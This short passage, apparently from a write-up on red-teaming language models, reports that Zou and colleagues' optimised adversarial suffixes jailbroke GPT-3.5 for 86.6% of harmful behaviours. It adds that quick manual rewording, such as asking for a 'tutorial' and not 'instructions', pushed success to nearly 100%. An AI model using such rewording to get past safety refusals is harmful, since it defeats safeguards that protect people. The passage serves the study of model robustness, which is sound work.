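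Even a simple change of approach can find vulnerabilities that the first attack missed. Zou and colleagues tried several of their optimised suffixes on GPT-3.5, and at least one worked for 86.6% of harmful behaviours. One of the researchers then reworded the requests for the remaining behaviours by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Simple changes, such as asking for a "tutorial" instead of "instructions", brought the success rate to nearly 100%. A longer search for suffixes might never have found those prompts, because it would have left the wording of the requests unchanged.
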